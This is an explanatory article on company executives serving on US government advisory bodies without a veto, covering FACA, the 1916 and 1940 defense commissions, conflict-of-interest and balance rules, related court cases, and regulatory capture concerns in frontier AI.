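# Industry executives on government advisory bodies without a veto: composition, independence and frontier AI

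## What an advisory body without a veto is

An advisory body is a group, mostly of people from outside government, that recommends what a government should do and leaves the decision to officials. It may be called a council, board, commission, panel or task force. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 such bodies in the United States federal government in the 2023 fiscal year. The Department of Health and Human Services had 264 and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had three.

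One kind of advisory body is made up of the heads of companies that the government regulates or may soon regulate, sometimes with a trade union leader. American presidents used such bodies around both world wars, and the federal government has used them for artificial intelligence since 2024. The members make no decisions and have no veto, so they cannot stop a decision that others want to take. Whether the government gets good advice or the companies mainly get a hearing depends a good deal on who picks the members and what happens to advice that nobody in office wanted.

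### From deciding to advising

The legal powers a body can hold form a rough scale, which an invented case can illustrate. Chemical plants must stop each reactor for a safety inspection every five years, and a minister wants them to do it every year. Her six-member board consists of the heads of five chemical companies and the leader of the union whose members run the reactors. The company heads prefer the five-year rule but would accept inspections every three years. The union leader wants them every year. The board votes five to one for every three years, and the minister disagrees.

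If the board has the power to decide, three years becomes the law. The minister can argue or ask the legislature to take that power away.

A board with only a veto cannot impose a three-year rule, but it can block a one-year rule. The five-year rule then stays in force, which suits the companies better than the rule they voted for. A veto is most useful to those who are content with the current rules. Because the minister knows this, he or she will probably bargain, and the result may still be three years.

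Power over the agenda is harder to see from outside. Here the minister makes the decision, but only on proposals that the board chooses to send her. The company heads send two drafts, one requiring inspections every three years and the other every four, and she picks three. Nobody has overruled her, but she never received a proposal for annual inspections. The board could also send her nothing until after the next election.

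A board whose advice triggers a duty to respond has less power than one with a veto. The minister can sign the annual rule against the board's advice, and the rule stands, but she must then publish her reasons for rejecting the advice within, say, ninety days. Responding takes staff time and causes her some embarrassment if her reasons are thin. It also gives journalists, and perhaps a court, reasons they can scrutinize.

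When the board can only advise, the minister can receive its report and sign the annual rule without explaining the decision. Members who object can resign or complain in public, though they could have complained in public without joining. The union leader does better on this board than on one that makes decisions, where the company heads would outvote him every time. On an advisory board, his dissent may be the part of the report that the minister reads.

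American law puts federal advisory committees at this lowest level by default. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), now a chapter of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), a committee may only give advice unless another statute or a presidential directive provides otherwise. Only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do about the advice. Committees that advise the President have slightly more standing. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the President or a delegate must tell Congress, though not the committee, either what he proposes to do or why he will do nothing. The section that requires this response sets no penalty for failing to give one.

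An advisory body can influence a decision without having any legal power over it. A minister with no reactor engineers of her own may read in the board's report that annual stops would cause a chlorine shortage. If she cannot check that claim, she may accept it and settle for a stop every three years.

### Why governments ask and executives accept

The most obvious reason for a minister to convene a board they can ignore is to learn what its members know. Company heads know what an inspection costs and which plants would struggle with it. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that in technology those experts work for dominant companies with a stake in the advice.

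An advisory body can also help a government secure cooperation. A government that cannot run the reactors itself needs the firms and the workforce to carry out its orders. An executive who helped shape a rule will find it awkward to denounce it a year later, and a union leader who sat through the same meetings can explain the result to members who might otherwise resist it.

The remaining motive is public reassurance. *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a study of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology from 1990 to 2023, distinguishes two roles. In the instrumental role, members supply knowledge that officials lack. In the symbolic role, they lend their prestige to decisions that the president may already have made. Officials also use committees to delay a decision or to take the blame for an unpopular one. A single body can play both roles, but the roles require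 different designs. If the public sees the government steering the members, it has less reason to trust their substantive advice, but such steering does much less harm to a body whose main job is to show support.

The executives give up time for a vote that binds nobody, and in return they get mostly access and early information. Lee Metcalf, a Democratic senator from Montana, described this exchange at a hearing in November 1971, in remarks that the Center for Public Integrity reprints. "Information is an important commodity in this capital," he said, and people could benefit their cause by getting it to policymakers or from them. Rivals who did not know about a meeting could not rebut what the participants told officials there. On the invented board, a company head who learns in March that the minister plans to require annual inspections can book the inspectors, or start lobbying the legislature,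 before a competitor hears the news in June.

In June 2010, President Barack Obama told departments to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists to advisory committees because lobbyists had "special access that is not available to all citizens". His memorandum, which is printed in the U.S. Code beside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, did not exclude a chief executive who employs lobbyists but has not registered as one.

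Some executives may value the public reassurance as much as the government does. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised the railway president Charles Perkins not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission regulating the railways under the act "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while that supervision was almost entirely nominal. The commission was a regulator, but his reasoning applies easily to a board with no powers. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the letter and warn against relying on it. It is evidence of what one interested lawyer expected, not of how the commission acted.

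### What FACA is for

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) governs how the executive branch sets up, runs and closes advisory committees. It applies to nearly any group that the President or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice, unless every member is a regular federal employee. A committee needs a written charter and a fairly balanced membership, and it must normally meet in public. It expires after two years unless the government renews it or a statute sets a longer term. The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees the system. Its *Statutes and Related Legislation* traces the Act from a House investigation in 1969 and 1970 to President Richard Nixon's signature on 6 October 1972.

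Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act partly because nobody knew how many advisory committees there were. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1972), the report that accompanied the bill, put the number of advisory and interagency committees at between 2,600 and 3,200. One agency had first listed 383 advisory committees, then 420, then 511. The House committee worried more about who sat on them. It saw a great danger that special interests would use their seats to promote private concerns, and it expected open meetings and full minutes to make that harder. In *Food Chemical News, Inc. v. Davis* (1974), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia similarly described the Act's purpose as controlling the advisory process and letting the public see how agencies obtain advice from private individuals.

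### Independence from industry and from the executive

In the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), Congress asked for advice free of improper influence from both special interests and the authority that appoints the committee. The two kinds of independence need separate terms. Independence from industry means members are free to give advice that would cost their own firms or their sector money. Independence from the executive means they are free to give advice that the appointing government dislikes, without the government ignoring, silencing or dismissing them.

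The House report describes the Advisory Council on Federal Reports, which several national business organisations had formed at the request of the government's budget office. Its members met officials to discuss a questionnaire for a proposed national inventory of industrial wastes. No conservation, clean water or consumer group took part, so only industry advised the government on how to ask companies about their waste. U.S. Senate hearing papers include minutes from June 1964 and August 1968 of the council's panels on an industrial waste survey, and a letter in which Louis Clapper of the National Wildlife Federation complained that the council's committees had no members from outside industry.

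The National Commission on Urban Problems cost $1.5 million, and the White House staff refused to accept its final report. A commission that is fully independent of industry can still fail in this way, because the White House is the only recipient of its advice. To prevent a repetition, the House Committee on Government Operations proposed a bill requiring the President to make an agency responsible for evaluating such commissions' recommendations and, where appropriate, acting on them. The Act now says only that the President may delegate that task.

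The chemical board shows that independence from the minister and independence from the industry are separate. If a trade association names the five executives and the minister cannot remove them, they can tell her that her rule is foolish, but all their advice may still favour their firms. Five retired inspectors who own no shares, serve at her pleasure and hope for another appointment will give her advice that costs the industry money when she wants it, and perhaps only then. Executives whom she can dismiss, and whose firms depend on her ministry's contracts, may have neither kind of independence. Inspectors with fixed terms and no stake in the industry would come closest to having both, though they might lack the current knowledge of the plants that made her consider executives.

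Protecting an advisory body from company influence can expose it to government influence, and vice versa. Funding is the usual example. A publicly funded body does not have to ask interested companies for money, but the government can decide how much work it does. *Public advocates, private advisors* reports that President Bill Clinton's science council was so short of money that one member, David Shaw, personally paid for a report on educational technology that he chaired. His payment made the report independent of the budget office but dependent on a private funder.

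### Capture and frontier AI

People who distrust boards of executives usually worry about regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own through its own intent and action. Labour unions and other groups can do the same. When capture is weak, the public still gains something from the regulation, but when it is strong, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency.

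The intent requirement makes this test hard to meet. If the minister gives way and adopts the three-year interval, the companies benefit, but that proves little, since she may have concluded that annual stops were themselves dangerous. Anyone who alleges capture would have to argue for the interval that served the public best, show that she moved away from it, and show that the company heads intended the change and plausibly caused it. The test doesn't require bribery, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that capture in AI need not be corrupt.

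A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Only a handful of firms qualify at any time. A minister who doubts the five chemical executives can hire a retired plant engineer to check their advice, but few people outside the leading AI developers have worked on a frontier model. *Law Proofing the Future* lists rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, and cites AI as a prime example. The 2025 framework argues against a central AI regulator, but it also says that frontier firms could hold great influence over the political system. It proposes private governance as the remedy, so concern about company influence does not by itself settle how much the government should regulate.

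The main cases are all American. Congress created the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense in 1916, and its members included a railway president and the head of the American Federation of Labor. President Franklin Roosevelt revived it in 1940 as the National Defense Advisory Commission, whose members included executives from General Motors and United States Steel and a leader of the clothing workers' union. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which President George H. W. Bush created in 1990, includes company executives, scientists and engineers. The Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, formed in 2024, included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

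## The wartime commissions of 1916 and 1940

In August 1916, while the United States was still neutral in the European war, Congress used the Army Appropriation Act, an annual spending bill, to create a Council of National Defense, made up of six cabinet secretaries, and an Advisory Commission of outsiders to help it. Finney (2025), in *Council of National Defense*, describes the motive as largely electoral. Republicans had been campaigning for military preparedness, and President Woodrow Wilson wanted to take the issue away from them before the November vote.

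The commission's terms are still in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The six secretaries nominated up to seven people for the President to appoint. Each needed "special knowledge of some industry, public utility, or the development of some natural resource", or some other qualification that satisfied the Council. Members received travel expenses but no pay. They reported to the Council, which could itself only investigate and recommend. The Council could also set up further committees of unpaid specialists. These sections do not address members whose companies sold goods to the Army.

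Wilson announced the commission's seven members on 11 October 1916. In February 1917, each took charge of a committee in his own field, as the archivist Greg Bradsher explains in *The Council of National Defense*.

| Member | Position | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Willard | President, Baltimore & Ohio Railroad | Transportation and communications |
| Howard Coffin | Vice president, Hudson Motor Company | Munitions, manufacturing and industrial relations |
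| Julius Rosenwald | President, Sears, Roebuck | Supplies |
| Bernard Baruch | Financier | Raw materials, metals and minerals |
| Samuel Gompers | President, American Federation of Labor | Labour |
| Hollis Godfrey | President, Drexel Institute | Engineering and education |
| Franklin Martin | Secretary-general, American College of Surgeons | Medicine and sanitation |

Four of the seven members came from business or finance. Wilson said in a statement printed in the New York Times that the government could not have bought the time of some of these men, and that "Americanism" was their only motive. But the act let them keep their company posts, so they still had an interest in what the government bought.

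### Suppliers who advised on their own sales

The commission first met in December 1916, four months before the United States entered the war. The War Department had no plans for equipping a large army, according to Time's *Economic Front*, and the commission began to work out what a million men would need. Most of the people who knew how much leather, steel or wool the country could produce were in the business of selling it. Two weeks before the declaration of war, Baruch had committees of industry leaders working on nine materials, including rubber, nickel and spruce wood.

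Franklin Roosevelt bought steel under this system as assistant secretary of the Navy. Roosevelt (1940) described the process to reporters in a *Press Conference* on 28 May. The Navy told the munitions board, an offshoot of the commission, that it needed structural steel for destroyers and listed the firms that could make it. The board might answer that Bethlehem was fully booked but Carnegie had room, and that it had already settled a schedule of prices. The Navy then ordered from Carnegie and reported to the board every week. If the steel ran late, the board found out why, and Willard tried to keep the railways clear for it.

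The Navy legally made every decision in that story, but in practice it relied on the board to know who had spare capacity, and somebody else had fixed the price. Roosevelt was recalling events from 23 years earlier and wanted a new commission to sound practical, but he had no obvious reason to play down the Navy's part.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard gives a harsher account in the Mises Institute's *War Collectivism in World War I*. He writes that the commission told businessmen to form committees to sell their products to the government and fix the prices. Other committees, made up of leading industrialists from the same trades, negotiated for the government.

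Congress acted against such conflicts in the Lever Act of August 1917, a law mainly about food and fuel. Section 3 barred anyone who advised the government, paid or unpaid, from soliciting a contract in which he had a financial interest. An adviser also had to disclose such an interest in writing before he recommended a contract.

By 1918 the buyers and sellers at least had separate organisations. About sixty government "commodity sections", staffed almost entirely by businessmen from the relevant industries, dealt with more than 300 "war service committees" that the industries had appointed under the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Grosvenor Clarkson, a former secretary of the Council who wrote a history of the effort, admired the arrangement and said, in a passage Rothbard quotes, that the two groups "were of the same piece". Separating them may have stopped a man from recommending his own firm's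 bid, but the government still negotiated through people who shared the sellers' outlook.

### How the War Industries Board took over

The supplier committees could influence purchases, but the commission could not stop the armed forces from competing for goods. *War Industries Board* (Beede, 2014) reports that parts of the Army competed with the Navy, and with each other, for scarce materials. In March 1917 the Council set up an interdepartmental committee to reduce the overlap. It met twice a week until November but could only suggest cooperation. The cabinet secretaries were busy with their departments and the commissioners with their committees. In December the Council tried a conference of the heads of the main war agencies, which lasted until April 1918.

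Wilson had created the War Industries Board inside the Council on 28 July 1917, as a clearing house for the government's industrial needs. It had much the same trouble. Secretary of War Newton Baker, who chaired the Council, backed his own department's bureaus against the board. Willard chaired the board for about two months that winter. Wilson then gave it stronger powers, appointed Baruch chairman in March 1918 and removed it from the Council in May.

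The stronger board could decide whose orders came first. A manufacturer who refused to cooperate risked losing the materials for the rest of his business. Even so, Baruch had to negotiate with the steel and motor companies, and Beede rejects the legend that Baruch was an economic dictator. As the board grew, the commission had less to do. The Council stopped work in June 1921, when Congress stopped funding it, but the 1916 statute remained law.

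### Was the commission a secret government?

After the war a Republican House set up a Select Committee on Expenditures in the War Department, under William Graham of Illinois. The Star (Christchurch)'s *President Wilson* (1919), a cable from Washington, summarises Graham's accusation that Wilson had illegally organised the Council before the declaration of war and thereby created "a secret government" that wrote war legislation and befriended big business. Rothbard later made a similar case. He calls the commission the Council's "actual operating agency" and says that, months before the United States entered the war, it designed the systems for war purchasing, food control and press censorship.

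Congress had authorised the Council, the commission and their committees in August 1916, so the claim that they were illegal is wrong. Their existence was not secret either, because Wilson gave the members' names to the press eight weeks before they first met.

The censorship claim looks wrong too. Franklin Martin, the surgeon on the commission, wrote in his memoir *The Joy of Living* that censorship first came up at a commission meeting on 2 April 1917, days before the declaration of war. At a joint meeting the next day, Baker told the members that the President had already put the Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, in charge of it. Martin was hardly neutral, but he gives dates that can be checked against the commission's minutes in the National Archives.

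Graham and Rothbard are more convincing about purchasing. Baruch's committees were at work before the war, and the commissioners and their subcommittees did much of the work that the six secretaries had no time for, so it is fair to call the commission an "operating agency". But it had not necessarily taken over the Council's authority. In April 1917, for example, Gompers's committee drafted a declaration on labour standards, which went to the commission and then to the Council, where the secretaries approved it before publishing it. Rothbard also overstates the later power of the War Industries Board. He says it gave out contracts as it saw fit, but Beede found that the armed forces continued to set their own procurement priorities.

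Graham's inquiry was itself partisan. In an article reprinted in Sunday Magazine's *Investigating the War* (1919), one Democrat complained that the Republicans meant to keep their investigations "boiling along" into the presidential campaign. The committee split on party lines when it reported on the building of Army camps. According to the Associated Press, the Republican majority report estimated a loss of more than $78 million on sixteen camps, and the Democratic minority report defended the administration.

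### Roosevelt revives the old law

In May 1940, with German armies overrunning western Europe and an election six months away, President Roosevelt revived the commission under a law from 1916. *Preparing for Defense*, a chapter in the official history of the mobilisation, explains why. A new bill could have set off a partisan fight and ended in legislation that restricted him. The Army and Navy had their own mobilisation plan, but it called for a single administrator with greater powers than the chairman of the War Industries Board had held. Reviving the commission required no vote in Congress and created no rival to Roosevelt.

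He named seven advisers on 28 May and told reporters how much of their time the work would take.

| Member | Position | Field | Expected workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Knudsen | President, General Motors | Industrial production | Full-time |
| Edward Stettinius | Chairman, United States Steel | Industrial materials | Full-time |
| Sidney Hillman | President, Amalgamated Clothing Workers | Employment | Almost full-time |
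| Chester Davis | Federal Reserve governor | Farm products | Part-time |
| Ralph Budd | Head of the Burlington railway | Transportation | Part-time |
| Leon Henderson | Official, Securities and Exchange Commission | Price stabilisation | Part-time |
| Harriet Elliott | Dean of women, University of North Carolina | Consumer protection | Setting up only |

Only three of the commission's seven advisers ran companies, and farmers and consumers were now represented. EBSCO's *Roosevelt Uses Business Leaders for World War II Planning* notes that the commission drew on a wider range of interests than the earlier War Resources Board. But the two advisers with urgent, full-time work were the heads of General Motors and United States Steel. The seat for consumers gave them less influence while their adviser was still setting up an office to track prices.

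The 1940 commission had no chairman. When a reporter objected that it would be hard to function without one, Roosevelt answered, "Let Mac be the chairman; he is the secretary." He meant William McReynolds, one of his administrative assistants. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense* (1946) attributes the lack of a chairman to the statute, which did not provide for one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1916 commission worked under the same statute and had two chairmen in turn, Godfrey and Willard. Roosevelt seems to have preferred a commission without a chairman.

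He also let the Council lie dormant, so the advisers answered to him directly. The minutes for 21 June 1940 show the effect. Knudsen was late because he and the budget director were discussing a plan to expand industry for the Army. Henderson asked whether all the members should have heard about such a plan. McReynolds replied that the President had ordered it directly and that it had needed quick action. Davis then asked for a way to learn what his colleagues were doing, because he had heard rumours about woollen cloth contracts that mattered to farmers. A member of this commission could therefore miss a major decision on which he was willing to advise.

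### Advisers who approved contracts

According to the official history, Roosevelt meant the seven to advise and did not intend them to act as a group. The next chapter, *Laying Administrative Foundations*, describes how they soon began meeting regularly and came to see themselves as a single body. The commission also began to approve military contracts and review companies' applications for tax relief on new defence plants.

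When Roosevelt announced the 1940 commission at a press conference, he said it would approve which factory received a government order and at what price, although only the Army and Navy could sign the contract. An approval that officials routinely wait for is close to a decision, whatever the statute calls it, and the people giving this one had recently come from industry. According to Time's *Business Draft on Business*, Knudsen's staff included the president of a glass company as his executive assistant, a former General Motors parts expert who ran ordnance production, and the chairman of the car maker Studebaker, who handled machine tools.

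These men helped the government place defence orders, which manufacturers did not want in 1940, partly because Congress had investigated munitions makers from the previous war. Knudsen and Donald Nelson, who coordinated purchases, pressed and persuaded manufacturers to accept the orders. Between June and December the government awarded almost $10.5 billion in contracts, over nine times what the War and Navy Departments had spent on military purposes in fiscal year 1938. Very little of this had yet produced finished weapons.

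The commission's business members also brought their industries' worries with them. Producers feared that the country would have too many factories after the emergency, and according to the official history, this fear influenced the commission's work. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, was hesitant to pay for government-owned plants, and people on the commission who disliked such plants encouraged its hesitation. The agency eventually agreed to own plants that private investors would not build. Advice from people with a stake in the outcome seems to have caused delay, though the official history gives no estimate of how much.

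Critics blamed the delays on divided authority and wanted one person in charge. In late November, at Roosevelt's request, Knudsen proposed a director of industrial mobilisation with control over production, labour, prices, transport and foreign trade. He assumed in the proposal that the post would go to the adviser on industrial production, the position he held himself. Industrial and financial groups wanted such control, and the War and Navy Departments mostly supported them. Roosevelt refused, and in his *Press Conference* of 20 December (Roosevelt, 1940) he instead announced an Office of Production Management, with Knudsen as director, Hillman as associate director, and the secretaries of War and the Navy as the other two members.

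In January 1941, reporters again asked Roosevelt why he did not want a single responsible head for the Office of Production Management. "I have a single, responsible head; his name is Knudsen and Hillman," he said, comparing the pair to partners in a law firm. According to the official history, the partnership worked better than its critics expected. The office had real power to set priorities for deliveries, but for most other purposes it could only advise, plan and coordinate. For example, it could tell the War Department that the department had requested too few tanks, but could not increase the number itself.

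The commission formally continued to exist while new agencies took over its work. By October 1941 its only active function was certifying defence plants for tax relief. Congress voted to remove that function too, and the commission held its last meeting on 22 October. In January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt replaced the Office of Production Management with the War Production Board and put Nelson in charge.

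### The dollar-a-year men

Many of the executives in these agencies were "dollar-a-year men", who took a token dollar from the government while their companies kept paying their salaries. This gave the government managers it could not otherwise have afforded, but it also put people paid by its suppliers in a position to influence what it bought.

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, was worried about defence contracts before he investigated the industry executives working in government. He warned in 1941 that defence spending could "make the big men bigger" and ruin small firms, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. That March, the Senate voted unanimously to create a special committee, led by Truman, to investigate the defence programme. The committee published a harsh first annual report in January 1942.

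The report's criticism of dollar-a-year men did not depend on bribery. Glotzer (1942), a writer in the Trotskyist press, quotes its argument that a company that lent an executive also obtained "other and less tangible" returns. An executive in a production office learns early of orders and shortages, and he can unintentionally favour his old firm if its methods are the ones he understands. The committee recommended that dollar-a-year men cut their ties with their companies. Howe (1942), another Trotskyist, complained that this was the report's only recommendation and that the report did not hold Roosevelt responsible, though he had appointed the men.

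Nelson replied that he could not run war production without the dollar-a-year men, Time reported. He had a case, because few people outside the large manufacturers knew how to organise mass production, and some executives might have refused to serve if Washington had required them to resign from their companies. But complaints continued within his own board. Later in 1942, Truman's committee published a report (U.S. Senate, 1942) on Robert Guthrie's charges about how dollar-a-year men had run the conversion of consumer-goods factories to war work. Conversion made the conflict of interest acute because a factory that switched to weapons stopped making the goods its owner sold in peacetime.

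### What labour won and what industry won

Gompers began by bringing more than 150 people to Washington on 2 April 1917, including union presidents and representatives of the National Association of Manufacturers. The meeting led to a Committee on Labor that soon had about 375 members, with a railway manager and a bridge manufacturer on its executive committee. The Council of National Defense's *Organization of the Committee on Labor* (1917) includes the executive committee's declaration that neither employers nor workers were to use the emergency "to change existing standards", and that states were to keep enforcing their health and labour laws.

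In return for that protection, Gompers accepted a concession in the same declaration, which urged state legislatures to let their governors suspend labour laws whenever the Council requested it. Ten days later the committee had to explain that it had not meant standards should be lowered, and it asked unions not to strike for arbitrary wage changes before trying mediation. In May, Wilson received the committee at the White House and promised to use his influence, "as far as it goes", to preserve the legal safeguards.

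Workers kept striking, with nearly 3,800 strikes in 1916, more than 4,400 in 1917 and more than 3,300 in 1918, according to the notes to the Samuel Gompers Papers. Membership of the American Federation of Labor rose from about 2.07 million in 1916 to 2.73 million in 1918. Gompers's seat may have helped, but war production also made workers scarce, and a separate National War Labor Board later handled disputes. His contribution to the growth cannot be determined from these figures.

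Hillman's main success on the 1940 commission was a statement of principles, which it adopted on 31 August. The statement favoured a 40-hour week so that defence plants would take on the unemployed, with overtime pay for longer hours. It said defence work should comply with federal labour laws, including the National Labor Relations Act, which many employers would have liked to escape. It also opposed discrimination by age, sex, race or colour. Roosevelt sent the statement to Congress. The commission's endorsement of labour conditions on contracts mattered because the War and Navy Departments were impatient with them. But the statement did not bind contractors. When a reporter at the December press conference asked about conflicts such as a Ford Motor Company contract that Hillman had not known was coming, Roosevelt answered by pointing at a chart.

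The industrialists' gains were easier to measure in money. In the First World War the government set prices high enough to give the least efficient producers a fair profit, so efficient ones made very large profits. Clarkson, who approved of the system, called it "a tremendous invigoration of big business and hard on small business". In October 1940 Congress let companies write off the cost of defence plants quickly against tax, and the War and Navy Departments applied the rule generously, approving some plants that would be useful in peacetime. But Roosevelt insisted on tying the tax relief to an excess-profits tax, and public money paid for most of the new war plants anyway.

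So Gompers and Hillman gained mainly recognition and promises, while the industrialists gained profitable orders and a tax law. That comparison is a little unfair to the labour members, because some of their achievement was to preserve existing protections, which is less visible than winning new ones. The industrialists also did not owe all their gains to their seats. Glotzer relays the Truman committee's finding that copper, lead and zinc producers had held back output until they got better prices. Companies the government depended on would have had bargaining power even if no executive had joined a commission.

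### Working power and its limits

Like the minister with no reactor engineers, the purchasing departments lacked the relevant expertise, so neither commission needed legal authority to influence what the government bought. Once officials got used to waiting for an adviser's approval, they rarely had a practical alternative.

But the commissions could not make government departments obey. Willard and Baruch had expertise, but as advisers they could not settle a fight between the Army and the Navy, and in 1940 Henderson could not find out about the Army's plans in time. In both wars the government had to set up bodies with more authority, which it staffed largely with its existing advisers. Willard and Baruch went on to chair the War Industries Board, Knudsen and Hillman ran the Office of Production Management, and Nelson led the War Production Board. Advisory seats had served as a trial for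 executive office, though the statute contained no rules for choosing people with that in mind.

Both commissions also had an advantage that a regulator's advisers may lack. The government wanted companies to produce more, which companies will generally do if the price is high enough. Even then, there was friction whenever the national interest called for factories that might later stand idle. The wartime record provides much less evidence of how executives behave when the government asks them whether to restrict their industry.

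## Who may sit: appointment, balance and conflict-of-interest rules

The 1916 statute required commissioners to know an industry but not to disclose what they owned in it. Two later sets of rules now apply to candidates for American advisory committees. FACA governs the mix of people on a committee, and conflict-of-interest law limits the matters on which a member with money at stake may advise. The conflict-of-interest law covers only some members, and the appointing agency has a good deal of say over which ones.

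To see how the rules fit together, suppose Ruth Hale runs one of the five chemical companies from the earlier example and owns $2 million of its shares. An American agency wants a committee to advise it on how often chemical plants should stop their reactors for inspection, and a trade association has suggested her as a member.

### From nomination to appointment

Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that before the agency can appoint anyone, it has to file the committee's charter with the agency head, the congressional committees that oversee the agency, the General Services Administration and the Library of Congress. The charter sets out the committee's mission and duties, and federal regulations also require it to specify the expertise that members need. Its wording therefore favours some candidates. Hale, for example, would suit a charter that calls for experience of running reactors but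 not one that calls for research on workplace injuries.

The agency then decides which points of view the committee needs. Under the regulations, it should consider the groups that the advice could affect and look widely for candidates. Until 16 December 2025, it also had to write a membership balance plan explaining how it would find members and judge the balance among them. The General Services Administration's *Federal Management Regulation* (2025), a revision meant to match the Trump administration's deregulatory priorities, ended that requirement.

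The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used to spend about two years choosing members. *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy* (Murphy, 2026), a ruling by a federal district judge in Massachusetts, describes the process. Staff emailed thirty medical and professional organisations, past members and academic centres to ask for names. Candidates sent in letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed them. On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all seventeen members and announced the first replacements two days later.

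Neither Hale, however qualified, nor the union can insist on a seat, because a federal appeals court held in 1983 that the Act gives nobody a personal right to appointment. People left out can only complain about the balance of the committee as a whole.

### The balance test and the Grace Commission

The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee will perform, but it does not define the phrase. It also requires provisions to stop the appointing authority or any special interest from inappropriately influencing the committee's advice, which should come from its independent judgement. Congress addressed both requirements to the drafters of future legislation, then added that the President and agency heads must follow them where applicable.

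An early case is the President's Private Sector Survey on Cost Control, a body made up entirely of business leaders. President Ronald Reagan announced it in February 1982 to find savings in the federal government, and it is usually called the Grace Commission after its chairman, the industrialist J. Peter Grace. At Congress's request, the government's audit office (GAO) looked into who was taking part and who was paying, and published its findings in *The President's Private Sector Survey on Cost Control* (1982).

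The National Anti-Hunger Coalition, which spoke for recipients of federal food benefits, sued because the commission had no member representing them. It lost at first. The appeals court accepted that executives alone could do the commission's job, because that job was to apply private-sector expertise to the cost of running the government.

The commission then went further, proposing in its report on the Department of Agriculture to repeal food benefits that Congress had written into law. This was a question of policy rather than management, and it affected people who were not represented on the commission. In July 1983, in *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declared that the commission had violated the balance rule in developing and approving those recommendations. The court ruled for the government on everything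 else, and its order did not require the commission to withdraw the proposals or add a member.

Balance therefore depends on what the committee is for. In 1988 another court allowed a presidential commission on privatisation to do without a critic of privatisation, since its main task was to identify suitable government activities, not to decide whether privatising them was wise. Because the agency sets the committee's task, this gives the government a lot of room in choosing members. A court may see nothing wrong with a committee of five chemical executives if the agency asks them how to make inspections cheaper, but the people who work beside the reactors have a much better claim to a seat if it asks how often inspections should happen.

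### Why judges disagree about enforcing balance

In 1988 the consumer group Public Citizen and several allies sued over a committee that advised the Department of Agriculture on bacteria in food. Of its eighteen members, six worked for food companies, six for federal agencies, two for food research firms, two for universities and two for state governments. None worked for a consumer or public health organisation. The government counted six members from industry, but Public Citizen counted ten, because the research firms had food companies as clients and both professors had consulted for the industry.

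Friedman, Silberman and Edwards (1989), the three appeal judges in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, wrote separate opinions and disagreed on whether this was lawful and whether it was for the courts to decide. Friedman thought the committee was lawful. He reasoned that its work was technical, so scientists could provide a fair balance without a consumer advocate, and that the official who appoints a committee has wide discretion over how to balance it. He also thought two of the government scientists could fairly represent consumers.

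Silberman would have dismissed the case without ruling on the merits. American courts do not review an official's decision if the statute gives them no meaningful standard to judge it by, and he could find none in the words "fairly balanced". He thought the possible viewpoints on food safety were almost endless, and that choosing which ones to balance was a political decision. Every member was already a consumer, since everybody eats. Public Citizen spoke for consumers who wanted more regulation, but other consumers believed that regulation raised prices by more than it was worth.

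Edwards replied that judges apply vague standards all the time. The Supreme Court, for example, had reviewed a road scheme under a law that let highways cross parks only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. Congress had passed the balance rule to limit officials' discretion, and the House report had cited the all-industry panel on industrial waste as a committee that would break it. Edwards thought a committee on contaminated food with no consumer member was much the same.

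Silberman and Edwards also disagreed about how to identify a member's point of view. Edwards would infer it from the member's job and background, because he did not think Congress wanted courts to examine each member's opinions. Silberman objected that Congress had asked for a balance of viewpoints, not incomes, and that large corporations are sometimes the strongest supporters of regulation. He has a point. If Hale's company has already installed expensive safety equipment, she may welcome a strict rule that her rivals cannot yet meet. But Edwards's test, though cruder, is one an outsider can check, whereas a test based on opinions would be hard to run, and an agency could pass it by choosing the most agreeable person from each camp.

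Public Citizen lost by two votes to one, although only Silberman thought a court could not decide the question. But a month after the judges heard the case, the department appointed a medical professor whom Public Citizen had recommended.

Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether judges can review a committee's balance. Smith (2008), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health v. Office of the U.S. Trade Representative*, agreed with Silberman that they cannot, at least for trade committees. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020), the First Circuit held that judges can ask whether a committee's balance is fair in light of its function. That case concerned an Environmental Protection Agency policy that kept scientists with agency grants off its advisory committees.

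The same year, in *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund v. Barr*, a court in Washington ruled on the civil rights organisation's challenge to a presidential commission on policing. All the commission's members came from law enforcement, and it had met largely in private. The judge said one could question the wisdom of such a commission in a year of national argument about race and policing, but that his role was to apply the Act. He found the commission unbalanced and held that courts could review a commission's balance, because Congress had passed the Act to constrain executive discretion.

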